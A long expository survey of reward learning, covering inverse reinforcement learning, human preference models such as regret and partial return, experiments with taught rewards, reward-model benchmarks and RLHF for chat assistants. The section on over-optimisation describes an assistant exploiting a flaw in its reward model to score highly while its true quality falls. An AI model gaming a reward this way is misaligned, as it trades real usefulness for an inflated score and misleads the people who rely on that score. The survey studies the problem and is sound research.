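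This measure has a serious gap, because a flat reward, which is the same everywhere, makes all behaviour equally good and so would score a perfect 0. The guarantees have the same gap. To avoid such rewards, the method picks the remaining reward that best separates the demonstrators from a much worse policy. A second test used a stricter measure, with a small language model that learned to score chains of arithmetic steps. The inferred scores ranked the correct answer above one with at most one error 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method and 50% for a flat reward. Neither test trained a new policy on the inferred reward.

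If the experimenter doesn't know the limits, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This works if the validation data include known rewards, but Shah and colleagues' results show that the check can mislead if the data contain only behaviour to predict.

### Agents that are still learning

None of these methods accounts for the learning agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study. If an observer knows only that such an agent's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn only which action is best. For example, a person who always watches thrillers may dislike everything else or be indifferent between genres, and never has to reveal which.

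The observer can recover the full reward, up to an added constant, if the agent follows the Boltzmann formula and its estimates of the rewards converge to the true values. The observer takes the logarithm of each action's share of the agent's choices so far and divides it by β. Early exploration distorts these shares, but the distortion shrinks as the agent makes more choices. If the agent's average error shrinks as 1/√t over t choices, the observer's error shrinks at almost the same rate. The observer must know β and wait until the agent has tried every action, and the guarantee weakens when the agent rarely chooses some of them. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

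## Tests with people

Success with simulated agents may not extend to people. The closest thing to a ground truth for people is a reward that the experimenter has taught them, and a test of this kind has four steps:

1. Teach people the rules of a task and what each outcome is worth, and let them practise.
2. Show them pairs of short recordings of behaviour and ask which they prefer.
3. Give their answers, but not the taught reward, to the learning method.
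4. Optimise a policy for the inferred reward and score it on the taught one.

This asks more of a method than Hong and colleagues' lunar-landing test, which used ten people's play to infer a single number.

### Three ways to compare two recordings

To learn from comparisons, a method has to assume how people make them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared the usual assumption, *partial return*, with an alternative based on *regret*. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat *change in expected return* as a third. All three preference models use the logistic Bradley–Terry formula, but each gives a recording a different score, f:

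$$\begin{aligned}
f_{\text{partial return}} &= \sum_t r_t\\
f_{\text{change in expected return}} &= \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})\\
f_{\text{regret}} &= -\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Partial return is the sum of the rewards in the recording. Change in expected return also includes how much the agent's expected future reward rose or fell between the start and the end. Regret adds up how much less reward each decision was expected to bring than the best available one, regardless of how things turned out.

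A tram on the café street can separate all three. These studies do not discount the future, so with a reward of −1 per move, the first square is worth −3 and the second −2. Suppose a tram from the first square goes straight to the café half the time and to a depot nine moves from the café the other half. Taking it is worth −1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−9) = −5.5, so it is a mistake that loses 2.5 on average. Someone then compares two recordings of a single move, one in which the walker steps forward and one in which the walker takes the tram and happens to arrive at the café.

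| Preference model | Score of the step | Score of the lucky tram ride | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | An even split |
| Change in expected return | 0 | 2 | 88% prefer the tram ride |
| Regret | 0 | −2.5 | 92% prefer the step |

When every action has only one possible outcome, regret and change in expected return give the same scores, but partial return can still differ. If one walker steps forward twice from the first square and another waits there twice, each loses 2, so partial return predicts that people will split evenly between them. The other two models predict that 88% of people will prefer stepping forward.

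Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify every optimal policy, even if people make no mistakes. A recording has zero regret exactly when all its decisions are optimal, so the recordings that nobody ranks below any other reveal the optimal actions. The result requires people to recognise optimal behaviour. It also applies only to the environment that people judged, so the inferred reward may not transfer to another.

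Partial return has no such guarantee. Adding the same amount to every moment's reward does not change how people compare two recordings of the same length, but it can change the best behaviour in a task that can end early, as on the café street.

### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues taught people to direct a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. A coin added $1 and a roadblock took $1 away. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the episode. These amounts did not affect participants' pay, which was $5 for everyone. Participants practised on small maps that each introduced one or two rules, played two episodes on the main map, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of recordings, most of which lasted three moves.

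The researchers discarded the data from 58 of the 143 participants because they did too badly on a test of the rules, and from another 35 because they preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one at least once. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

The researchers tested each preference model on these answers by giving it the taught reward, fitting only the scale, and measuring how well it predicted held-out answers. The average log loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which means the typical probability assigned to a person's answer was 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret's lead is probably larger here than it would be on randomly chosen pairs, because the researchers chose many pairs on which the two models disagree.

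Neither regret nor partial return fully describes how people answered. A more flexible model, with separate weights on the value of the starting position, the rewards and the value of the final position, had a log loss of 0.55. With the weight on the rewards set to 1, people's answers implied a weight of 0.94 on the final position's value and −0.53 on the starting position's. Regret requires 1 and −1, while partial return requires 0 and 0. People therefore took account of where the van ended up, but only partly allowed for the value of where it started.

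### How often the inferred reward worked

Knox and colleagues then tested whether a preference model that describes people's answers better also leads to a better reward. They started with simulated answers on 100 randomly generated maps with varying rewards. Each preference model produced its own set of answers, and a method that assumed the same model learned a reward from them. The table shows how many of the 100 inferred rewards led to near-optimal behaviour, meaning a normalised return above 0.9.

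| Comparisons | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

(The paper does not specify whether these counts come from noisy or noiseless answers. Its formula for normalised return also divides by the optimal return alone, which is presumably a slip, since an optimal policy would then not score exactly 1.)

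These results show how informative people's answers would be if people followed each model perfectly, but not what happens when the assumed model is wrong. In a further test, the researchers gave each method answers generated by the other model. The partial-return method did better on answers generated by regret than the regret method did on answers generated by partial return. Assuming regret therefore helps more when people compare by regret, but may do more harm when they don't.

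The difference between the models was larger when outcomes depended on chance, because a ranking of outcomes does not show whether a gamble is worth taking. In small grids where some squares led to a gamble, the regret method gave near-optimal behaviour in all ten problems at each of four settings of the stakes. The partial-return method failed in all ten when the gamble could win 1,000 or lose 50. With noiseless answers, it also failed in all ten when the gamble could win 100 or lose 1,000.

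Knox and colleagues split the 1,812 comparisons made by people into equal parts and inferred a reward from each part. With about 181 or more comparisons per part, both methods always gave near-optimal behaviour. With about 91, 36 or 18, the regret method succeeded more often. Its advantage in average return was statistically significant at 91 and 36 (p = 0.007 and 0.003) but not at 18 (p = 0.08).

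The perfect record from 181 human comparisons is not comparable with the 86% and 97% from 300 simulated ones. The human test used one map, and the researchers used the taught reward to help choose informative pairs. The simulated test used 100 maps and random moves. In both tests, the method had to find only a handful of weights because it was already given the relevant features, such as brick and coins. The researchers also tuned both methods on the main delivery map using simulated answers generated from the true reward, which an experimenter could not do with a person's own preferences.

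The results depended heavily on which pairs people compared. After the first round, which supplied 79% of the final comparisons, the regret method had a normalised return of 0.999 and the partial-return method had −12.7, far worse than moving at random. Nearly all the recordings in this round were the same length, so the answers could not show whether an extra move was good or bad. The researchers then collected a second round to help the partial-return method, including pairs in which one recording ended sooner than the other. They also set the reward after the end of an episode to zero for this method. When they later removed only the pairs with early endings, the partial-return method's score returned to −12.7.

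Knox and colleagues also tested the rewards inferred from human answers on 100 other maps with the same scoring rules. The regret and partial-return methods did about equally well at four of the seven data sizes. The regret method did better at the other three, and at two of those the partial-return method failed about twice as often. But none of the differences in average return was significant (p > 0.2), so the evidence that the regret method infers rewards that transfer better to other maps is weak.

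### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a target preference model, rather than looking for a model that fits people better. They did this in three ways: displaying the relevant score beside each recording, training people to calculate it, and rewording the question. The table shows how many answers the target model predicted correctly when it used the taught reward and assumed no noise. The last column shows whether a method that assumed the target model reached near-optimal behaviour more or less often with these answers than with a control group's.

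| Change | Target model | Control group | After the change | Near-optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | More often |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | More often |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Less often |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | More often |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | More often |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | More often |
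| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | More often |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | More often |
| Rewording, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | More often |
| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Displaying the score had the largest apparent effect. In the main round, 39 people saw each recording's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither (the control group). Nobody could use this in practice, because calculating the scores requires the true reward. The comparison is also weaker than the others, because the groups judged different pairs. Recordings that ended early appeared in about 46% of the pairs for the partial-return group and 41% for the regret group, but in only 21% for the control group. The partial-return method needs such pairs, and they may also be easier to judge, so they may explain some of the improvement. The control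 answers may have been reused from the earlier delivery study, because they came from 42 people in one round and 8 in another, which matches that study's total of 50.

In the training experiment, each of the three groups of ten people judged the same 500 pairs, 50 per person. People in the partial-return group learned to calculate a path's "score so far". They practised on 18 pairs from other maps, with feedback on 12. The regret group learned to add to this score the best score still obtainable from the end of the path. Because both paths in a pair began at the same place and the game involved no chance, ranking them by this total is the same as ranking them by regret.

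Both trained groups' answers moved towards the target model. But the experimenters asked these groups which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned, while they asked the control group which path they preferred. The trained groups were therefore applying a rule they had been given. On average, they rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7 for partial return and 6.3 for regret.

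Training people towards partial return made their answers fit the model much better, but the inferred rewards got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues again suspected that the cause was missing early endings, since most of the recordings now came from random moves. They added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early, and labelled them using the true reward. The partial-return method then succeeded more often at every data size. This supports their explanation, but the added labels relied on the reward the method is meant to infer, so the result does not show that the training would have worked with better-chosen pairs and human answers alone.

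Oddly, the partial-return method learned good rewards from the answers of people trained to judge by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it may have inferred each action's *advantage*, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), and treated it as the reward. In the café street example, the advantage is the reward of the walker who only dislikes standing still, and that reward failed after the roadworks.

A practical version of training would teach people the rule in one game and have them use it in another, where the experimenters need not know the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with a game about a spaceship. Training towards partial return carried over, but training towards regret did not. People in the regret group found it harder to concentrate (2.4 versus 1.2 on a 7-point scale of difficulty) and were less confident that they could calculate the score. The researchers therefore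 attribute the failure to mental fatigue.

They also argue that there was less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return. This comparison holds for log loss but not for accuracy, which was 73% for untrained people under regret and 86% for trained people under partial return.

Rewording the question takes much less effort than training people. The experimenters asked nine people which path "has better immediate outcomes", to encourage comparisons by partial return, and nine others which path "reflects better decision-making", to encourage comparisons by regret. A control group of nine said which path they preferred. Only the partial-return wording had a significant effect on the answers. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?"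 was meant to encourage comparisons by change in expected return. It did not significantly affect the fit of that model, but it significantly improved the fit of the regret model, which the researchers had not intended.

The significance tests overstate the evidence for these results. They treat each answer as independent, although one person gave up to 50 answers and most groups had only nine or ten people. For training towards regret, the paper reports a p-value of 0.0025, but a standard test on the published percentages gives about 0.02, and allowing for repeated answers from the same people would weaken the result further. For the success rates, the experimenters divided each group's answers at random ten times. Every division reused the same answers, so this could not show how much the results would vary with a new group of people.

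### Ratings instead of comparisons

If both recordings in a pair are terrible, a comparison cannot reveal this. In a rating task, people see one attempt at a time and label it, for example, as bad, neutral or good. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose a way to learn from such labels, called R4. It repeatedly draws one attempt from each of the n rating classes, predicts their returns, and ranks them from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest. It then adjusts the reward to reduce

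$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2$$

where τᵢ is an attempt, R̂ is its predicted rank and c is its rating. Suppose people rated three attempts as neutral (1), good (2) and bad (0), but the inferred reward ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. An ordinary ranking jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives the method no indication of how to improve, so R4 uses a smoothed ranking that changes gradually with the predicted returns.

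Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no mistakes and the preference class includes the true reward, the best-fitting rewards are exactly those that place every attempt above all attempts with lower ratings. These always include the true reward. An earlier rating method from White and colleagues (2024) can exclude the true reward because it pushes attempts with the same rating towards the same return.

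The guarantee is limited because many wrong rewards can also put the rated attempts in the right order. R4 uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't learn how much better "good" is than "neutral". If all the rated attempts last equally long, adding a constant to every moment's reward doesn't change their order, so R4 can have the same problem that made the partial-return method fail.

In a study where people rated behaviour in two simulated robotics tasks, R4 did better than the 2024 method, despite large differences between participants. The participants also reported that rating took little mental effort. This is encouraging for the use of ratings to collect data, but R4 could do better than another method without finding what each participant wanted. The guarantee also does not cover inconsistent ratings, which may account for some of the differences between participants.

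### Behaviour outside the laboratory

Field studies, such as Ziebart and colleagues' study of taxi drivers, record people pursuing their own goals. Researchers cannot observe those people's preferences directly, so they can test only how well a method predicts behaviour.

The experiments with taught rewards show why predictive accuracy is not enough. Training people towards partial return improved the model's predictions of their answers but made the inferred rewards worse. In the spaceship game, training towards regret did not improve the predictions, but the inferred rewards succeeded more often. The first result has a known cause and the second may be chance, but a field study would have revealed neither. A model of taxi routes that correctly predicted 79% of the distance could have an equally serious error in its reward, and that figure would not reveal it.

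Psychologists have studied how people infer each other's preferences. In *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning* (2011), Jern, Lucas and Kemp had participants sort a large number of observed decisions by how strongly each one indicated a preference. They then compared two kinds of explanation for how people make these judgments. The *inverse decision-making* account holds that people have a model of how preferences lead to choices and work backwards from the choice, much as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does. The *feature-based* account holds that people rely on cues, such as how many alternatives the person turned down.

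Inverse decision-making and a rule that counts rejected options can agree on simple cases. Suppose a friend either likes comedies by 1 unit more than other films or has no preference, with both equally likely at first, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Seeing the friend choose a comedy over one other film raises the probability of a preference to 59%. Seeing the friend choose it over four other films raises the probability to 67%. The counting rule would also treat the second choice as stronger evidence, so researchers need many varied decisions to distinguish the two explanations. The sorting task included such decisions, and the results favoured inverse decision-making.

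This suggests that people make roughly the same kind of inferences as these algorithms, but not that either reaches the right answer, because the algorithms were compared with the participants' judgements. The same was true when Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a walk to a doughnut shop. If people and an algorithm both overlook someone's short-sightedness, they will agree on the wrong preference.

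### When the reward is not the person's own

One objection to the delivery study is that participants learned a short list of prices and answered as if they cared about them, rather than expressing their own preferences. Their own preferences would be harder to recover, because they might lie outside the method's preference class and would differ between people. The study could pool the answers of 50 participants because it had taught them all the same reward.

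The researchers also made recovery easier by removing 93 of 143 participants, including 35 for giving answers that conflicted with the taught reward. This is reasonable if the aim is to study people who understood the game. But when studying people's own preferences, an experimenter has no known reward to check answers against. Someone who seems to prefer hitting the sheep may be careless, may have misunderstood, or may really want to hit it.

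Even the people who remained may have acted on something other than the taught reward. Their pay was fixed, so they lost no money by ignoring the game's prices, and some may have wanted to avoid hitting a sheep more than the $50 penalty implied. A method that correctly inferred this would receive a lower accuracy score. Paying people according to the taught reward would reduce this problem but not remove it.

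Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. When they teach participants a reward function, they can check the inferred reward against it. If the preferences are the person's own, a question about "better decision-making" might lead the person to answer as they think an expert would, and no one could tell whether the inferred reward had moved closer to what the person wanted. The researchers also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train a system.

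Still, a taught reward is useful for testing how people turn a reward into answers, which simulations have to assume. It can also expose errors that would be hard to detect if people answered from their own preferences. The partial-return method scored −12.7 because it was wrong about whether an extra move was good or bad. That error did not affect how accurately it predicted comparisons between recordings of equal length, so without the taught reward, the researchers could have noticed it only by watching the van avoid its destination.

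A stronger design would randomly assign people to learn different rewards for the same map, then check whether the method could infer from each person's answers which reward they had learned. If it inferred nearly the same reward for everyone, its success in the original game would be due more to the features and settings its designers chose than to people's answers.

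## Language models: human raters and recovered training goals

Developers of chat assistants also infer preferences from comparisons, but they lack the short list of features that made the delivery game easy. They show people two replies to a prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a *reward model* to predict these choices. A reward model is usually a language model modified to give each reply one number. They then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers often judge a reward model by its held-out agreement.

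Language models can also take the place of the person whose preferences are being inferred. Experimenters can train a model on a reward they chose, treat its replies as observed behaviour, and check whether inverse reinforcement learning recovers that reward.

### What disagreement does to a score

Held-out agreement can't reach 100% if raters disagree. Suppose a share m of raters prefer the more popular reply in a pair. A reward model ranks the two replies the same way whoever is answering, so it can match at most a share m of the answers. Two raters picked at random agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². If C is the best possible score over all pairs, and a is how often two raters agree, then

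$$a \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

To see why, let x = 2m − 1, which lies between 0 and 1. Then C = (1 + the average of x)/2 and a = (1 + the average of x²)/2. The average of x is at least the average of x² and at most the square root of the average of x².

If two raters agree 68% of the time, the best possible score for a reward model is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if every pair splits the raters 80 to 20, and 68% if they are unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A reward model that scores 68% might already have the best possible score, or it might be 12 points below it. To find out which, an experimenter needs several raters for each pair.

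Disagreement among raters also makes reward models harder to tell apart. On pairs that split raters 80 to 20, a model that always picks the popular reply scores 80%, and one that picks it nine times in ten scores 74%. If each label is instead the majority answer of three raters, their scores rise to 90% and 82%. Scores from datasets with different labelling rules are therefore not comparable. Even a perfect score would mean only that the model had learned the majority's choice on each pair, which may not be the option with the greatest average benefit.

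### Benchmarks with right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using questions where one reply is better by a stated standard. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and the replies come from people and 20 language models.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a reply right | How the researchers checked |
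|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then by hand |
| Maths | 183 | Correct answer | Majority vote, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | A language model with written criteria, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | By hand, for the method but not for every item |
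| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | By hand |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores one right reply and three wrong ones, and earns a point if the right one scores highest. Random guessing would earn 25%. Ties questions have several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the differences among the correct colours. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Ties has far fewer prompts than Focus, so each Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much.

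Right answers make the scores easier to interpret, but a high score then means that a reward model recognises accurate, relevant and suitably cautious replies. It doesn't show that the model has learned what a group of raters wants, such as how long or formal a reply should be. Mistakes by the language models that check the replies can also enter the answer key. This risk is greater in some specialised benchmarks. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) describes an earlier legal benchmark in which language models supplied all the preference labels.

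### Scores in 2026

The first *RewardBench* (2024) used one chosen and one rejected reply per prompt, and reward models now score close to the maximum on it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared reward models on it, and the best averaged 93.6%. One of those models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 93.1% on the old benchmark but only 73.1% on RewardBench 2, which has three wrong replies per prompt. The extra wrong replies explain part of the drop. A model with a 93.1% chance of ranking the right reply above each wrong one would rank it first 81% of the time if the three chances were independent. The rest of the drop suggests that the new questions are harder.

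*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly higher scores than the best in the original RewardBench 2 results. Its system is a general language model that follows a written evaluation procedure and opens resources, such as checklists or a code runner, when it needs them. The table compares it with a conventional reward model and with OpenRS, which uses criteria written for each item. RM-Bench tests whether a model notices subtle errors and ignores style, and JudgeBench tests whether it recognises correct answers to hard problems.

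| System | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, asked directly | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| OpenRS | 84.0 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Skill-RM | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM with OpenRS resources for each item | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 |

The lead of 85.0 over 84.1 may be due to chance, because some RewardBench 2 domains are so small that a score of about 84 has a standard error of roughly one point. The extra resources in the last row also give the judge information about individual items that a conventional reward model does not have.

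A high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. IF-RewardBench tests whether a model can rank replies by how well they follow instructions. Chen and colleagues list a Kendall correlation of 0.133 for the Skywork model on this benchmark. If there are no ties, this means it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of Skill-RM built for instruction following reached 0.524, or about 76% of pairs. Precise instructions was also the Skywork model's weakest domain on RewardBench 2, at 66.3%, but its strong results on safety and focus raised its average.

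### More comparisons and larger models

Held-out agreement improves quickly at first and then levels off, even while the reward is still getting more accurate. A wrong estimate costs agreement only when it reverses the order of two replies. Small errors reverse only pairs with nearly equal rewards, and raters are almost evenly split on those pairs anyway. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, and the estimated difference between two replies is typically off by a small amount s, the shortfall from the best possible score is about

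$$\frac{f(0)\,s^2}{4}$$

where f(0) is the density of true reward differences at zero. With a correct model and known features, s² shrinks as 1/n, so four times the comparisons cut the shortfall to a quarter.

Suppose the true differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The best possible agreement is then 78%. A reward model whose estimated differences are typically off by 0.5 scores about 1.2 points below that maximum, and one whose errors are half as large scores only 0.3 points below it. Halving the errors makes the estimated sizes of the rewards more accurate, which affects how a policy trades off risks, but agreement rises so little that an experimenter might conclude that more data are no longer worthwhile.

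Neural networks may not follow this formula, because they may learn the wrong features, and extra comparisons may not correct this, as in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks. For text, Malik and colleagues found that combining two preference datasets gave better average scores than using either alone, with every base model they tried. This result does not measure the effect of the number of comparisons alone, because combining the datasets also increased their variety. The Skywork dataset helped most with focus and safety, and the other helped most with factuality.

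The effect of model size is clearer, with larger models scoring higher. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports RM-Bench scores of 74.4%, 78.7%, 81.6% and 82.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The last doubling in size added only one point. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' own reward models scored 72.8% with 8 billion parameters and 76.1% with 70 billion.

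The choice of base model can matter more than its size. On RewardBench 2, the Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1% when built on Llama and 78.4% when built on Qwen3. In maths, Malik and colleagues found that their reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat those built on Llama models with 70 billion. They attribute this to the Qwen model's own mathematical ability, so part of a reward model's benchmark score reflects ability the base model had before it was trained on preferences.

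### From a good score to a good assistant

Reward models' benchmark scores predict the results of light optimisation fairly well. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 replies to each prompt in seven standard tests, used a reward model to pick one, and measured the quality of the chosen replies. Across 113 reward models, this quality had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The models ranged from poor to excellent, which tends to raise a correlation, so the benchmark may be less useful for choosing among the best few.

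Benchmark scores are much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts a model towards replies with higher rewards. Before this training, the assistant averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60 when they had the same base model and training prompts as the assistant. Results were much worse when either differed, so some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave little or no improvement.

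Earlier evidence was less encouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse assistants. Malik and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, which found that even an accurate reward model can train an assistant poorly if it gives the assistant's replies scores that are too similar, because the assistant then gets little indication of what to change.

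Another problem is *over-optimisation*, in which further training raises the inferred reward but lowers the true one. Suppose ordinary replies have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. One reply in 1,000 is worthless, but exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets a score of 2. The reward model then ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. If the assistant writes N replies and returns the one with the highest score, its average true reward is

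$$0.999^N \times \frac{N}{N+1}$$

| Replies to choose from | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.93 |
| 31 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |

The average score from the reward model rises throughout. A benchmark based on choosing among 16 replies would miss the problem, because the assistant finds the flaw less than 2% of the time.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried to describe this effect with general formulas. Researchers have since studied repeated rounds of training, where each round can amplify errors in the reward, and deliberately pessimistic reward models, which are harder to exploit. Malik and colleagues' PPO results provide little evidence about over-optimisation because the team reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so if an assistant improved and then got worse, its score came from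 before the decline.

### Raters with cognitive biases

Random disagreement lowers the best possible score, but a bias that most raters share can reverse the inferred reward. In the Linda problem, for example, people read about a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on their answers would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

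Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reduce the weight of suspicious answers by giving each one its own β. A separate language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen reply reflects a bias. The method then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls beyond it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The judge assesses the chosen reply and not just the question, so a rater who gets the Linda problem right still counts almost fully.

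A single β for everyone can't correct a shared bias. If three answers in four favour the biased reply, any fixed positive β leads to a reward that favours it too, and changing β only rescales the difference. With separate values, the correct reply wins only if

$$\beta_{\text{correct}} > 3\,\beta_{\text{biased}}$$

because, when the two replies have equal scores, each answer pulls the reward in its direction with a force proportional to its β.

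Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions with known correct answers. The smaller, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases: anchoring, base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy (as in the Linda problem), the gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size, overconfidence, the regression fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy. The larger, CogBias, provided about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. They generated the preference data without human raters, by marking the biased reply as preferred in a set proportion of cases, usually three in four. They then trained a reward model on this data and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model.

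On CogBias, the original language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training with any fixed β or with random β values cut its accuracy to about 2%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%. The table shows how the results changed with the share of biased answers.

| Biased answers for each correct one | Fixed β = 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
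| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, the adjusted method scored 8.3 points higher than the original model, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant. After training on BRU, a model answered 44.3% of CogBias questions about anchoring correctly, up from 37.7%. A model trained on CogBias did about as well as the original on a general test of truthfulness, so the training seems to have done little harm elsewhere.

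The improvement depends almost entirely on how accurately the judge detects each bias. Compared with training with a fixed β, correct answers rose by more than 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias, about 580 in total for CogBias, to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts there.

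These results show that a good judge can stop a reward model from learning errors that most raters make. They don't show how much the raters' answers contributed, because the baselines used fixed or random β and had no access to the judge's verdicts. A fairer baseline would be a reward model trained on the verdicts alone. The test also used questions with correct answers, but questions about preferences usually have none. If a rater prefers a cautious investment, a judge that treats caution as a bias would overrule what the rater wants. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

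### Recovering a language model's training reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used language models as the observed agents. Their test had four steps:

1. Choose a true reward, in this case a classifier that gives toxic text a low score.
2. Train a language model on this reward with PPO.
3. Collect non-toxic text from the trained model and toxic text from the model before training, and infer a reward that scores the first above the second.
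4. Check whether the inferred reward separates new toxic and non-toxic comments, and use it to train another model.

The study used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and 2,000 comments from the Jigsaw dataset, half of them toxic. It kept 500 of the comments for testing. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of the original model's internal features. The method's penalty for scoring a toxic text above a non-toxic one was twice as large as its credit for the right order.

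The paper's abstract gives up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences, but the main results are 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. These figures measure how often the reward puts a single comment on the correct side of a cut-off. Comparing a toxic comment with a non-toxic one is easier. If the scores follow normal distributions with the averages and spreads that Joselowitz and colleagues report, the two rewards would rank about 91% and 97% of such pairs correctly.

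Neither accuracy measures how well the method recovered the true reward, because both were scored against human labels. The inferred rewards matched those labels slightly better than the true reward did. A perfect copy of the true reward would repeat its mistakes and score lower. The method's input also specified which texts to prefer, so some of its accuracy may come from the original model's features and not from the trained model's behaviour. There is some reason to suspect this, because PPO reduced the larger model's rate of toxic replies only from 23.65% to 22.16%, yet that model's inferred reward was the more accurate of the two.

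Retraining a model on the inferred reward tests that reward more directly. In the smaller model, retraining on the true reward reduced toxic replies from 12.38% to 6.71%, and retraining on the inferred reward reduced them to 6.15%, with a margin of error of about one point. The inferred reward was therefore good enough to use for reducing toxicity in this model. When the initial training had gone badly, the inferred reward was no better than chance at classifying comments, and retraining on it raised toxic replies to 16.51%.

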